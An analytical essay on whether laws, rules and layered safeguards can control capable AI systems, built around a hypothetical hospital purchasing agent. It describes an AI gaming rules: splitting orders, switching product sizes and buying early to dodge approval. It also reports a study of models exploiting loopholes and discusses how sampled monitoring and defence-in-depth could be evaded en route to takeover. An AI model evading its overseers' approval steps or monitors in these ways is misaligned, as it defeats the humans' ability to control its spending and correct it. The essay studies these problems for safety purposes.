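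People are vulnerable to punishment because they have one body, a limited lifespan and a reputation that takes years to rebuild. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task loses little if its operator shuts down one copy while another carries on. However, the operator has powers over an AI that no court has over a citizen: it can search the system's records without a warrant, test the system in millions of situations before using it, retrain it, or restore an earlier version. The operator keeps these powers only while it can reach every copy, but they work even on an AI that fears nothing, so correction carries over from people to AI better than deterrence does.

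The clever people in the first premise are clever by human standards, so their overseers are roughly their equals. A gifted fraudster still has to sleep and can be in only one place at a time, and an ordinary investigator with enough documents can usually work out what he did. An AI that far surpassed its overseers might do things they could not understand even afterwards. This rough equality need not disappear all at once, because an AI may surpass people at some tasks and lag behind at others. The purchasing manager may know better than the agent what the wards need but be unable to check the software it writes to place its orders.

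People who commit large crimes also tend to need helpers. An embezzler needs a bank and a would-be dictator needs soldiers, and any of these helpers may refuse or inform. An AI that can copy itself may not need to recruit anybody, although copies with different tasks and experiences might not stay loyal to each other. At present, AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. This restrains them considerably, but the restraint will weaken if people hand those jobs to machines too. People can also come to depend on an AI, as happened at the hospital that could not suspend its agent because it had no human buyers left.

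A small police force can cope with a large population because few people commit serious crimes at the same time. A city can put dozens of detectives on one murder, but when thousands of people loot shops on the same night, most of them escape arrest. Copies of an AI could overwhelm their overseers in the same way without planning to, since whatever leads one copy to offend is likely to lead the others to do so too.

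The last advantage is time. Robert Moses never held elected office, but from the 1920s to the 1960s he dominated the building of roads, bridges and parks in New York, largely by mastering the bureaucracy that should have limited him. His career is a good counterexample to any claim that administration reliably controls clever people. But he grew old, and New York outlasted him. An AI does not age, and it works fast enough to place thousands of orders between quarterly audits. The hospital could impose waiting periods or a daily cap, but it would lose some of the speed it was paying for.

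The second premise is therefore true of some AI systems and false of others. A single purchasing agent that runs on the hospital's own computers and works at the stockroom's pace is about as controllable as a human buyer, and in some ways more so. A system that runs in many copies beyond its operator's reach, doing work its overseers cannot follow, lacks nearly all the conditions that make the control of people work. Success in controlling human buyers is good evidence that the purchasing agent can be controlled, but very weak evidence that such a system can be.

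Organisations may be a better comparison than individuals. A government or a large company can do far more than any one person, yet law restrains it too, which partly answers the objection about ability. A constitution that lists a government's powers is a kind of permission rule, and checks and balances deliberately make institutions less efficient where their designers foresaw danger. But organisations consist of people, so every condition described above also applies inside them. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can leak a memo. An organisation that replaced its soldiers and clerks with copies of one obedient or badly motivated AI would lose those internal restraints, and the historical record of controlling organisations would become a poor guide to controlling it.

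### Bostrom on legal systems

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks a legal system is perhaps the closest existing analogue to a set of rules that could govern a superintelligence acting in the world at large, but he does not find it close enough. Legal systems developed through long trial and error in societies that changed fairly slowly, and legislators can revise a law when it goes wrong. Most importantly, in his view, judges and juries apply "a measure of common sense and human decency" and ignore readings of a law that are logically possible but obviously unintended. He concludes that without these advantages, people probably could not write a complex set of detailed rules, apply it across very different circumstances and get it right the first time.

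Most legal codes support his point, since they contain many provisions that legislators added after somebody exploited a gap or got hurt. This way of improving the law works only if society survives each mistake and the people who benefit from a gap cannot stop the legislature from closing it.

Bostrom's conclusion applies most strongly to rules that developers build into an AI as its own goals. An agent with a flawed version of those goals has an instrumental reason to keep them, so the developers may not get a second attempt. The operators of an external regime can usually amend its rules. If the purchasing agent splits an order, the hospital can then forbid split orders. But some mistakes would remove the operators' power to amend the rules, such as leaving the agent a way to seize the accounts they would use to suspend it. Designers of a layered regime therefore need to get right at the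 start only the few rules that protect their ability to fix the rest.

A regime can also include a person who acts as a judge. The purchasing manager would recognise at once that three orders for dressings were really one purchase, while a program that compares logs with a written manifest would permit all three. But human judgement is slow, and courts normally apply it after the event.

### Would AI systems need law themselves?

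The argument so far has assumed that people must impose law on AI systems, but some writers hope that AI systems would have their own reasons to keep it. In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that in the long run it matters less whether robots share human values than whether humans and robots share a law that keeps the peace. Hanson compares a future among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a population that respects their property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

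Another of his posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act very differently. Strangers need only be similar enough to use these methods, which is a much weaker requirement than sharing values and makes the hope more plausible than it first sounds. But very capable AI systems might not want to use these methods with humans.

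*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, begins with the worry that a powerful creature would seem to gain by taking a human's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything the human might produce with it. The author had assumed that law would protect people from AI of roughly their own intellectual strength but not from AI far beyond it, and came to think this somewhat too pessimistic. This calculation of gain leaves out one protection for Hanson's retirees, which is that their hosts also expect to grow old and so have a reason to uphold a rule that protects the old. AI systems would not expect to become human, so they would need some other reason to uphold a rule that protects humans.

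The legal scholar Vincent Chiao raised a deeper doubt in a lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024). He argued that the value of governing people by law rests on very general facts about people. They can retain and process only so much information, they are prone to bias, favouritism and arbitrariness, and they find it hard to coordinate spontaneously on a large scale. General rules help them work around these limits. For example, a driver doesn't have to work out what every other driver intends, because everybody keeps to the same side of the road. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

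This weakens but doesn't remove the expectation that AI systems would adopt law because they needed it. Two AI systems with different goals could still come into conflict over the same resources, however much information they could process, so they would need some way to make agreements and trust each other to keep them. It is unclear whether that would be law and whether it would include people.

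In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a rule of law among AIs would not include humans. They doubt there will necessarily be several AI systems of comparable power, since one might dominate the rest or several might merge. If there are several, they may be able to build trust in ways that humans cannot. Two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that the other can verify their honesty, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. A human invited to help design the third AI could not tell a fair proposal from a swindle.

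Hanson's hope also requires AI systems to use the same law with humans as they use among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one AI would have no reason to distrust another for taking human property, just as nobody concludes that a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his own hen. The comparison is partly fair, because societies have often respected property within a group while taking it from outsiders, but it assumes that AI systems would draw the line between themselves and humans. They might draw it elsewhere if some of them worked for human owners, depended on human customers or had absorbed human ideas of property. In that case, an AI that robbed people would also worry its partners.

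### The city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to test how much power legal title gives. In a newly founded city, the law gives every important decision to ordinary mice, which choose by running over a board with the options written on it. The mice also own most of the property, and the law requires the human residents to obey them and to use the property for their benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power. They can't say when or how this would happen, but they think a legal order so poorly matched to the residents' abilities would not last.

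The prediction is surely right, but it is less clear why. The mice are far less intelligent than the humans, but they also have no police, no courts and no way of noticing disobedience. Any one of these disadvantages might be enough to ruin them, and the thought experiment changes them all at once.

Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was nine months old and could not enforce a decree. He kept his throne through a minority of some fifteen years, while a council of nobles governed for him and watched one another. Edward V inherited the same throne in 1483, aged twelve, and within three months lost it to the uncle who was his protector. Ordinary law protects weak owners in much the same way as the council protected Henry. Infants inherit estates, and trustees who could easily outwit them usually manage the money honestly, partly because a court can remove a trustee who doesn't.

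A legal order between parties of unequal ability can therefore last for years if somebody about as capable as the stronger party is willing to enforce it. The mice might keep their property for a long time if they had a well-funded trust outside the city, with human lawyers and police. The thought experiment shows only that a legal title fails without enforcement, not that the weak can never rule the strong.

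This leaves much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case intact, because their main claim is that humans would lack the leverage to enforce their rights. A baby king relies on adults, but a superintelligence might leave nobody of comparable ability on the human side. The comparison with mice is weaker at the beginning, when humans still control the computers, the electricity and the training of the AI. Mice never had any hold over the city's residents, did not build them and had no say in what they wanted. The comparison describes where people would stand if they lost all that control, but it gives no reason to think they must lose it.

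### Police with AI of their own

If enforcement needs somebody as capable as the offender, police, auditors and courts could use AI systems as powerful as the ones they watched. These AI investigators could work at machine speed, and a government could run as many copies as it needed, which would restore the rough equality of ability and the advantage in numbers. They might do better than human police do against human criminals, because an AI suspect has fewer rights against searches and lawmakers could require developers to build systems that are easy to inspect.

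If developers already know how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, the remaining danger is people who use powerful AI for crime. Giving the police equally powerful AI is then a sensible response, much as police adopted radios and fast cars. But if developers don't know how to do this, AI policing depends on first having some AI that people can trust, because an AI investigator may have the same defect as the AI it investigates. It could overlook offences or help to conceal them, and its human superiors would struggle to notice, because they needed its help with events they couldn't follow themselves.

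That is a serious difficulty but not a complete refutation, because an investigator needs less trust than the agent it watches. The hospital could buy a second AI from a different developer and give it the invoices and delivery records but no power to order anything. Its only task would be to flag orders that don't match deliveries, and people could test it by planting false orders. The second AI could go wrong without doing much direct harm, but its errors would still matter if they coincided with the purchasing agent's misconduct, which is more likely if the two models learned from similar data.

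Better detectives also don't help with irreversible harm, unless the police watch powerful systems continuously and stop them in time. A system watched that closely loses much of its autonomy and some of its usefulness. People who supervise the police face a similar problem. If they check every alarm, they may fall far behind the machines, and if they don't, the AI investigator decides what to do about the alarms they skip.

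There would also be a contest between concealment and detection, like the one between criminals and police, which has not made policing futile. However, equally intelligent sides would not necessarily do equally well. An offender needs to find only one method that the police have missed, whereas the police can watch everything the offender touches if somebody has arranged for records to be kept. The tax figures suggest that those arrangements matter more than the detective's intelligence. The IRS gets 99% accuracy on wages mainly because employers report them, and a more intelligent auditor with no invoices and no access to the stockroom would still have to take the purchasing agent's word for what it had bought.

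## Whether rules can cover every harmful route

Invoices and delivery records can show an auditor what the purchasing agent bought, but not whether the hospital had forbidden it. When the agent split its order for dressings into three, an auditor with perfect records would have found no violation, because the hospital had no rule against splitting orders. It could add one, but people who doubt that rules can constrain a capable AI expect the agent to keep finding other ways around the approval step.

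### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose an agent's best plan for reaching its goal is X, and its overseers forbid X because it does harm. If the agent chooses plans by how well they serve its goal, it will now choose the best remaining plan. That is often the plan most similar to X that the ban doesn't cover, because whatever made X useful probably makes similar plans useful too. AI safety researchers call this plan the nearest unblocked strategy, and it may do as much harm as X.

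The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must search for plans that serve a goal, since a machine that only repeats one action won't look for a substitute when somebody blocks that action. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list everything that resembles X. And the agent's goal must leave out something its overseers care about, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer a harmful substitute to a harmless one.

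Noughts and crosses is not rich enough. Anyone who wants to keep a program out of the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them can substitute for it. Chess is far too rich for such a check, but its rules completely define winning, which is what the program's makers want it to do, so they don't need a growing list of bans to make it play well. Buying supplies for a hospital meets all three conditions.

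A simple word can refer to a complicated category. For example, no short chemical description covers everything we call "poisonous" to people. A cook told not to serve anything poisonous understands the instruction only because she already knows a lot that it leaves out.

The pattern is familiar from the drug trade. Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, and sellers soon offered naphyrone, a different molecule with similar effects, which the government banned that July. Customers wanted the effect, whichever molecule produced it. A computer program has also found ways around rules. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front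 line, which the rules explicitly allowed. The organisers then made swapping slower. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed, including one that rewarded a fleet for sinking its own damaged ships so that they would not slow it down.

### Three bans on the purchasing agent

Avoiding approval serves the purchasing agent's goal, because approval takes days, during which prices can rise and stock can run out. Suppose the agent again needs £14,000 worth of dressings.

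The hospital first forbids ordering the same product from the same supplier more than once a week. The agent buys the dressings from three suppliers. The hospital extends the ban to the same product from any supplier. The agent then buys three sizes of dressing, which have different product codes but can be cut to fit by nurses. The hospital then counts all dressings ordered in a week as one purchase. The agent starts three weeks earlier and buys a third of the dressings each week.

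The third ban may also delay harmless orders. A ward that needs burn dressings in the same week that another needs plasters may now have to wait for approval, though neither order should need it. This problem is separate from whether each ban at least makes the next route harder to find.

The hospital might do better with a rule that limits the total the agent can commit each month without approval. All of these routes spend money, so the limit would cap the loss from every one of them, including those nobody has thought of. This approach works when every route to a harm requires something that the overseers can count. A spending limit would not protect the hospital from gradually losing its say over what it buys, because no single number measures that.

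### Why rules have gaps

Legal philosophers knew long before AI that rules cannot settle every case in advance. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture: general words have a core of settled cases and other cases in which their meaning is uncertain. He traced it to two human limits. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who made the park's rule wanted quiet, but they never weighed it against the pleasure of children with toy cars.

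The purchasing agent's loopholes are different because the wording was clear. An order for £4,700 is below £5,000. Exact figures and definitions can reduce open texture, which leaves honest agents unsure what to do, but they also make a rule easier to game because an agent searching for loopholes can see exactly where to stop.

Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every circumstance, but real ones rarely come close. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons. Nobody can think of every contingency, and working out and drafting the terms may cost more than the gaps would. Courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. One party may keep quiet about a gap that benefits it. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate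 or let a judge fill it when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to each of these in the design of reward functions, the formulas that score an AI's behaviour in training, and conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Most of these reasons also apply to the hospital's rules. The hospital would like to tell the agent to order only what the wards need, but no auditor could verify that, so it settles for a spending limit.

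Human contracts nevertheless work fairly well, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward counts only boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add terms that nobody wrote down. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

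An AI system therefore needs some source of unwritten terms. A fixed instruction to disturb as little as possible would be a poor source. The boxes might hold equipment that doctors urgently need, and then nobody would mind about the vase. But the vase might also be sacred to the patients the equipment is for.

### Why paint makers gave up lead

Incomplete rules do little harm if nobody is looking for the gaps. *Just Make a New Rule!*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who worry about endless loopholes misunderstand how rules work in human societies. Manufacturers made lead paint because it was convenient. When the United States banned it in 1978, they stopped, and they did not look for other ways to spread lead, because they only wanted to make paint. Some paints still contained mercury until that was banned in 1991, and manufacturers then stopped using it too. A second rule was needed,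 but not an endless series of them.

Income tax is different. People dislike having less money, so they under-report cash, move savings offshore and relabel private spending as business expenses. According to the author, people try hard to evade a rule when it blocks something they want for itself, or something that helps with almost any aim. Most rules block only a convenient means to an end, and people switch to another means.

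The hospital has rules of both kinds. If it bans latex gloves because some patients are allergic, the agent can buy nitrile gloves that do the same job, so it has little reason to look for a loophole. The approval step slows down every large purchase, so the agent always has a reason to get around it.

The division is less sharp than the paint example suggests, because complying with almost any rule costs money, and money helps with almost any aim. Volkswagen did not want to pollute the air with nitrogen oxides, just as paint makers did not want to spread lead. But meeting the limits on the road would have been expensive, so the company fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cut emissions properly only during official tests. Paint makers, by contrast, had acceptable substitutes for lead. How hard an agent looks for a way round a rule probably depends on how much worse off it would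 be with the best alternative the rule allows.

Overseers can therefore also reduce evasion by reducing what the agent loses when it complies. The hospital could promise an answer on every large order within an hour, or reward the agent less for low prices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on research showing that a strong incentive for work that is easy to measure can harm work that isn't. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, and a fixed salary may work better.

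The paint argument is least reassuring about the rules that matter most, which limit an AI's resources, require audits of its conduct and let people switch it off. These rules restrict instrumental goals, so a powerful system that pursued those goals at all strongly would keep trying to get round them. A layered regime also depends on these rules to correct its other mistakes. *Just Make a New Rule!* concedes that rules could not constrain a superintelligence, because people could not list all the nearest unblocked strategies. Its argument is about human society, where rule-makers and rule-followers have roughly equal abilities.

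Several readers thought it failed even there. One imagined a forum moderator who bans the word "moron", then "idiot", then "numbskull", as two members keep finding new insults. Eventually the list gets in the way of normal conversation. A ban on calling people children, for example, would also forbid captioning a family photograph "our children". A general ban on insults would be shorter, but somebody would have to judge what counts as an insult. The example fits the author's own account of when rules fail, because the two members want to hurt each other, but it also shows that such people needn't be rare or brilliant.

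Another reader objected that the rules themselves are a burden. Everyone has to learn them and work out how they interact, so each new rule is harder to absorb and helps less than the one before, and eventually a new rule does more harm than good. Others pointed out that real adversaries exist. Someone drafting a ceasefire has to assume that both armies will look for loopholes in it, and may end up with either an enormous document or an order to stay out and send nothing across.

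The last group of objections concerned judgement. Researchers never managed to write rules for recognising a bird in a photograph, and succeeded only with systems that learned from examples. The US Supreme Court had similar trouble defining obscenity. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote that he knew it when he saw it. The post's author replied that Ohio at least had a written law against obscene films, which people could read and reason about, and that a rule can be clear enough in English without being a computer program. Another reader added that the court later replaced Stewart's approach with a proper test, in *Miller v. California* (1973). People can know from that test which question a court will consider, but someone still has to judge what an average person, applying community standards, would think.

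### Permission lists

Some people who worry about nearest unblocked strategies favour permission lists, because these also block routes that nobody has imagined. Britain tried this with drugs. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 banned the supply of almost anything people take for its effect on the mind, except for listed items such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines, so sellers could no longer get around the law by inventing a new molecule. A government review in 2018 found that open sale in shops had largely ended, but that street dealers had taken over part of the trade. These dealers were breaking the law, and stopping them depended on detection and punishment, as with any other penalty rule.

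A list also gives less protection if its entries are broad. An entry such as "order dressings" would permit all of the agent's tricks with suppliers, sizes and dates. The hospital could instead list 600 products, each with a named supplier, a maximum price and a monthly quantity. The agent's choices would then be more like those in noughts and crosses, where somebody can check every case, though combinations of permitted orders could still cause trouble. Like the network barrier, such a list would be a hindrance during a shortage. It would hinder a research or negotiation agent even more, because people employ such an agent largely to think of things they have not listed.

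### Broad standards: the example of tax

Another remedy is to forbid the purpose a loophole serves, whatever form it takes. Tax authorities have long experience with loopholes. *Tax avoidance* (Seely, 2015), a briefing for the British parliament, describes decades in which governments legislated against each avoidance scheme as it came to light and advisers then designed new ones to get round the law. A senior tax official compared this to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else.

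Judges were the first to try a broader approach. In the early 1980s the House of Lords considered a scheme, sold ready-made to taxpayers, that moved money in a circle to produce a loss on paper. The only real loss was the promoter's fee. Each step was legal, but the judges looked at the series as a whole and refused to recognise the paper loss. Under the same reasoning, the agent's three orders for dressings would count as one purchase. But taxpayers could not tell how far the courts would take this approach, and in a later case Lord Hoffmann objected that it resembled a principle imposed on tax law regardless of what the statutes said.

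Parliament enacted a general anti-abuse rule for tax in 2013. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority HMRC, explains that the rule rejects an old judicial view that taxpayers may reduce their bills by any lawful means, however contrived. The rule applies to arrangements with a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This threshold is high, because a tribunal that thinks an arrangement unreasonable must also conclude that nobody could reasonably disagree. The rule does not affect ordinary choices, such as trading through a company instead of in one's own name.

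HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule* lists some signs of abuse, including contrived steps and a loss for tax purposes much larger than the real loss. HMRC can cancel the tax advantage and charge a penalty of 60% of its value.

The hospital could adopt a similar standard that forbids the agent from arranging purchases to avoid approval. This standard covers all three of the agent's responses to the bans, and others that nobody has imagined. The purchasing manager could apply it by asking whether the arrangement would make sense without the approval step.

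There is some evidence that such standards work. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, found that companies' tax avoidance fell significantly when countries introduced or strengthened general rules of this kind. The effect was strongest among companies that had avoided the most tax before, and in countries where the taxpayer must prove that an arrangement is acceptable. In Britain the tax authority must prove that an arrangement is abusive, and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. Citizens deserve that benefit of the doubt, but a purchasing agent has no obvious claim to it, so the hospital could require the agent to justify anything unusual. The hospital would need to check those justifications against other evidence, since a capable agent may be good at producing them.

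The main drawback of a standard is uncertainty. The IMF's *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016) advises governments not to impede ordinary business, but says that where to draw the line is a matter of degree. *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (Phillips and Stewart, 2013) found that the British guidance, when it first appeared, still left the position unclear for arrangements unlike its examples. Some countries let taxpayers ask for a ruling in advance. The purchasing agent could also ask for one, but that would bring back the delay it was trying to avoid. The people who apply a standard also gain discretion over others, which matters more when they are officials judging the companies that build AI.

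Standards don't necessarily replace detailed rules, either. *More Is Not Always Better*, by Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, assesses all the measures the European Union has adopted against corporate tax avoidance since 2015. These have reduced some ways of shifting profits abroad, but the extra revenue looks small compared with the added complexity, the cost of compliance and the distortion of investment. According to Seely, the tax lawyer Edward Troup argued in 1999 that avoidance was a normal reaction to a complicated system, and that a simpler one with fewer reliefs and exemptions would frustrate most schemes by making them less profitable.

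A standard also needs somebody competent to apply it. *Anti-Tax Avoidance Rules and Tax Complexity* reports that general anti-avoidance rules seem less complex in developing countries than in developed ones, presumably because authorities there often enforce them poorly. The hospital's standard would be equally undemanding if the manager had no time to look for patterns across thousands of orders. Tax officials can act after the event only because they can usually still recover the money.

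### Systems that read rules for their purpose

If a purchasing agent followed the evident purpose of its rules, the manager would not need to catch every trick. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building AI systems that follow the law, reason about rules as lawyers do, and borrow structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. Of these, legal reasoning bears most directly on loopholes, because courts have long applied rules to cases nobody foresaw, using precedents, conventions of interpretation and the purpose of the law.

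In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system to identify the owners of some anonymous social media accounts, using only public information. Its instructions include the vague phrase "respect privacy". A system trained in legal reasoning would compare similar cases and ask what the phrase was meant to protect. In the same way, the purchasing agent would ask why the hospital wanted a human to review large purchases, and send the manager a single order for £14,000.

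An agent can understand the purpose of a rule and still exploit its wording. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their possessions as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. It did this with both cheap and expensive objects, and even when it had 10,000 of them. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave more than one.

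Another test used a card game with scoring rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read in two ways depending on how the words are grouped. The researchers swapped the payoffs to see whether a model would change its reading to earn more points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than the other commercial models, though far less often than it could have. In one case it wrote out both readings, noted that the more natural one gave it 10 points, and argued for the one that gave it 90.

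These models are old, and the researchers had given them a goal that conflicted with the user's wishes, so the results do not show how often models look for loopholes in ordinary work. They do show that a model can understand a rule and still not comply with it. Kolt and colleagues regard the limits of AI legal reasoning as one of the main obstacles to systems that respect the spirit of the law. Better reasoning would help a willing agent comply, but it would also help an agent that wanted a loophole find and defend one.

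Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might adopt what Hart called the internal point of view, accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of merely avoiding its sanctions. That would remove the third condition of the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, because the agent would share the concern behind the rule. But this acceptance is very hard to verify, because an agent that accepts the approval rule and one that merely expects to be caught will both send the £14,000 order to the manager for as long as she is watching. Kolt and colleagues also warn that developers who train systems to score well on tests of legal compliance may end up with systems that break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

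Interpreting rules by their purpose has another drawback. Even a well-meaning agent can use a rule's purpose to justify breaking it. The certificate rule is meant to protect patients, so in a shortage the agent might conclude that uncertified gloves protect them better than no gloves. It might even be right, but the hospital would have lost the benefit of a clear rule. One answer is to forbid the agent from doing anything that defeats a rule's purpose, and also from citing that purpose as a reason to break the rule's wording. This would make the agent more cautious than a good human employee, and the hospital would need somebody on call to grant exceptions.

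An AI that reads rules well could also help the people who write them. Kolt and colleagues suggest using such systems to search existing law for loopholes and help close them. Before the agent started work, the hospital could ask a separate model to look for ways round its purchasing rules. Within a few minutes, the model would probably list split orders, product sizes and early buying. But it could not show that its list was complete in a domain this rich, and a more capable purchasing agent might find a route it had missed.

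## Whether adding layers makes evasion too difficult

A way around the rules that the hospital's rule-writers missed does no harm if the purchasing agent cannot use it. Defence in depth relies on this. Its designers accept that gaps will remain and try to make them too difficult for the controlled system to exploit.

### The unbeatability hypothesis

Arguments about dangerous AI often turn into a game of bans and loopholes, much like the hospital's with its split orders. One player gives a powerful machine a goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible without displeasing anybody. The other finds a disastrous way to reach it, perhaps injecting everyone with a drug that makes them happy. When the first player forbids injections, the second switches to a gas. After a few rounds they usually agree that constraints are hopeless.

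One defender of constraints replies that this conclusion needs an unstated premise, the "unbeatability hypothesis", which holds that the probability of a successful takeover stays above some high level however many constraints people add. But the game shows only that some loophole remains after each round, and that loophole may be much harder to use than the one before. If the probability of takeover fell from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the players would be debugging a design and should continue.

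The defender's argument uses two levels of ability. X is the level a system needs to take over the world without constraints, and Y is the level it needs to do so under a given set of constraints.

1. Every AI is fallible, and some tasks will always be beyond it.
2. Designers can add constraints until Y is far above X and above the ability of the first generally capable systems.
3. More capable systems are harder to build, so early ones will probably fall below Y.
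4. Adding constraints can therefore make takeover by an early system very unlikely.

The example is a machine that must make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing anyone's death or shortening many people's lives. Each condition alone leaves a loophole. A machine with only the cap might spend decades gathering power to make sure nobody switched it off before it made the millionth paperclip. A machine with only the deadline might release self-copying devices that kept working after the year ended. But the deadline rules out the decades of preparation, and the condition about deaths rules out the devices.

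### Whether another constraint raises Y

Y is the difficulty of the easiest remaining route, so a constraint raises Y only if it blocks that route or makes it harder. Suppose three routes to some harm require abilities of 30, 40 and 90 on an imaginary scale, so Y is 30. Blocking the easiest route raises Y to 40, but making the hardest route even harder leaves Y at 30. In the hospital, ten more checks in the ordering software would not stop an agent that could persuade the director to raise the spending limit.

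The hospital's successive bans on split orders hardly raised Y, because buying three sizes of dressing is about as easy as buying from three suppliers. The monthly spending limit did better because every route involved spending money. The defender expects takeover to be more like the second case. Whatever its plan, a machine trying to take over the world would have to stop armies and governments from interfering, which ordinary work such as making paperclips doesn't require. Designers can therefore constrain the steps that only a takeover requires. This is plausible for the final steps of a takeover, but the early ones may look ordinary, because a successful business also gathers money, computing power and influential friends as it grows.

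The defender challenges readers to keep inventing loopholes and ask whether the last is much harder to exploit than the first. For a human, it often will be, but people are worse at judging what will be hard for an AI, because its abilities may be very uneven. A plan that takes a page to describe might need only skills at which the system excels. The first premise doesn't settle the matter either, because the tasks that physics makes impossible for any machine don't include misleading a purchasing manager.

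The second premise is stronger than it needs to be, because constraints can work without making takeover impossible. A constraint helps if it makes the harmful route less attractive to the machine than the ordinary one. For example, if the machine can make its million paperclips in the factory it already has, conquering the world is a slow and risky way to get the same result.

### Faults in how a system learns its goals

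The defender addresses whether a safe goal exists, and deliberately leaves out the difficulty of giving that goal to a machine. Developers mostly train modern AI systems instead of programming their goals line by line, and a system may learn something that resembled the intended goal during training but differs from it elsewhere. The defender's example is a deadline that depends on the computer's clock, which the machine might learn to reset.

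This is a large exclusion for an argument about adding constraints, because the cap, the budget, the deadline and the condition about deaths all reach the machine through the same training. If that training goes wrong, the machine may lack all four, and it would then probably also lack a fifth condition added the same way. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

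Constraints outside the machine avoid this common cause. The purchasing agent's lack of a network connection limits it no matter what it learned in training. The defender's argument is therefore more convincing for a regime built around an AI than for the carefully worded goals in the example, provided that the outer layers don't share another weakness.

### Leaving a system no way to take over

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Carlsmith examines how far people could restrict what an AI can do. In the ideal case, the AI would never have an option with more than a trivial probability of leading to takeover. Preventing takeover would then not depend on its motives, though they would still affect how well it did its work. The purchasing agent is already close to this, since no series of orders for dressings will give it control of a country.

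For much more capable systems, Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle is what he calls superhuman strategies. Some are plans that people could not have thought of, and so cannot block beforehand. Others are plans that people could not recognise as harmful even as the AI carried them out. The second kind is worse because people may still stop a plan they had not imagined when they see it, but not if it looks to them like routine work. Carlsmith therefore sees an advantage in checking an AI's actions as they happen, since recognising a bad plan is usually easier than predicting every bad plan in advance.

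Checks can also be too few or too late. Suppose an overseer can examine only one action in a thousand, chosen at random, and the AI needs five harmful actions to escape its operator's control. The chance that none of the five is examined is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. If the AI needs 1,000 harmful actions, the chance that the overseer examines at least one rises to 63%. Even that may not help if the AI finishes all of them before the overseer reads the logs. Carlsmith considers these two problems less fundamental than superhuman strategies, because more computing power can make automated checks faster and more thorough.

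Designers can estimate Y by paying a team to attack the regime. They don't have to let the attackers cause real harm. If an escape would take five steps, for example, the team can attempt each step separately. But the attackers must be about as capable as the AI they stand in for, and they must really try. Even then, a failed attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail.

Carlsmith concludes that restricting an AI's options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence. To block the strategies of a full superintelligence, people would probably need superhuman-quality help from AI they had good reason to trust, and he thinks they should be very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on succeeding without it. He also thinks partial obstacles are useful, because lowering an attempt's chance of success makes it less tempting. This is close to the defender's conclusion about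 early systems, but Carlsmith is much less confident that designers can keep raising Y.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Using many layers is appealing largely because several mediocre safeguards seem to combine into an excellent one. If a regime has five layers that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

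Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a common cause that defeats all five, such as a stolen administrator's password. If *c* is the probability of the common cause, *f* the failure rate of each layer and *n* the number of layers, the probability that everything fails is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*ⁿ

For five layers this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001, or almost exactly 2%.

| Regime | Probability that every layer fails |
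|---|---|
| One layer | 10% |
| Five independent layers | 0.001% |
| Five layers with a 2% common cause | 2.001% |
| Ten layers with a 2% common cause | 2.000% |

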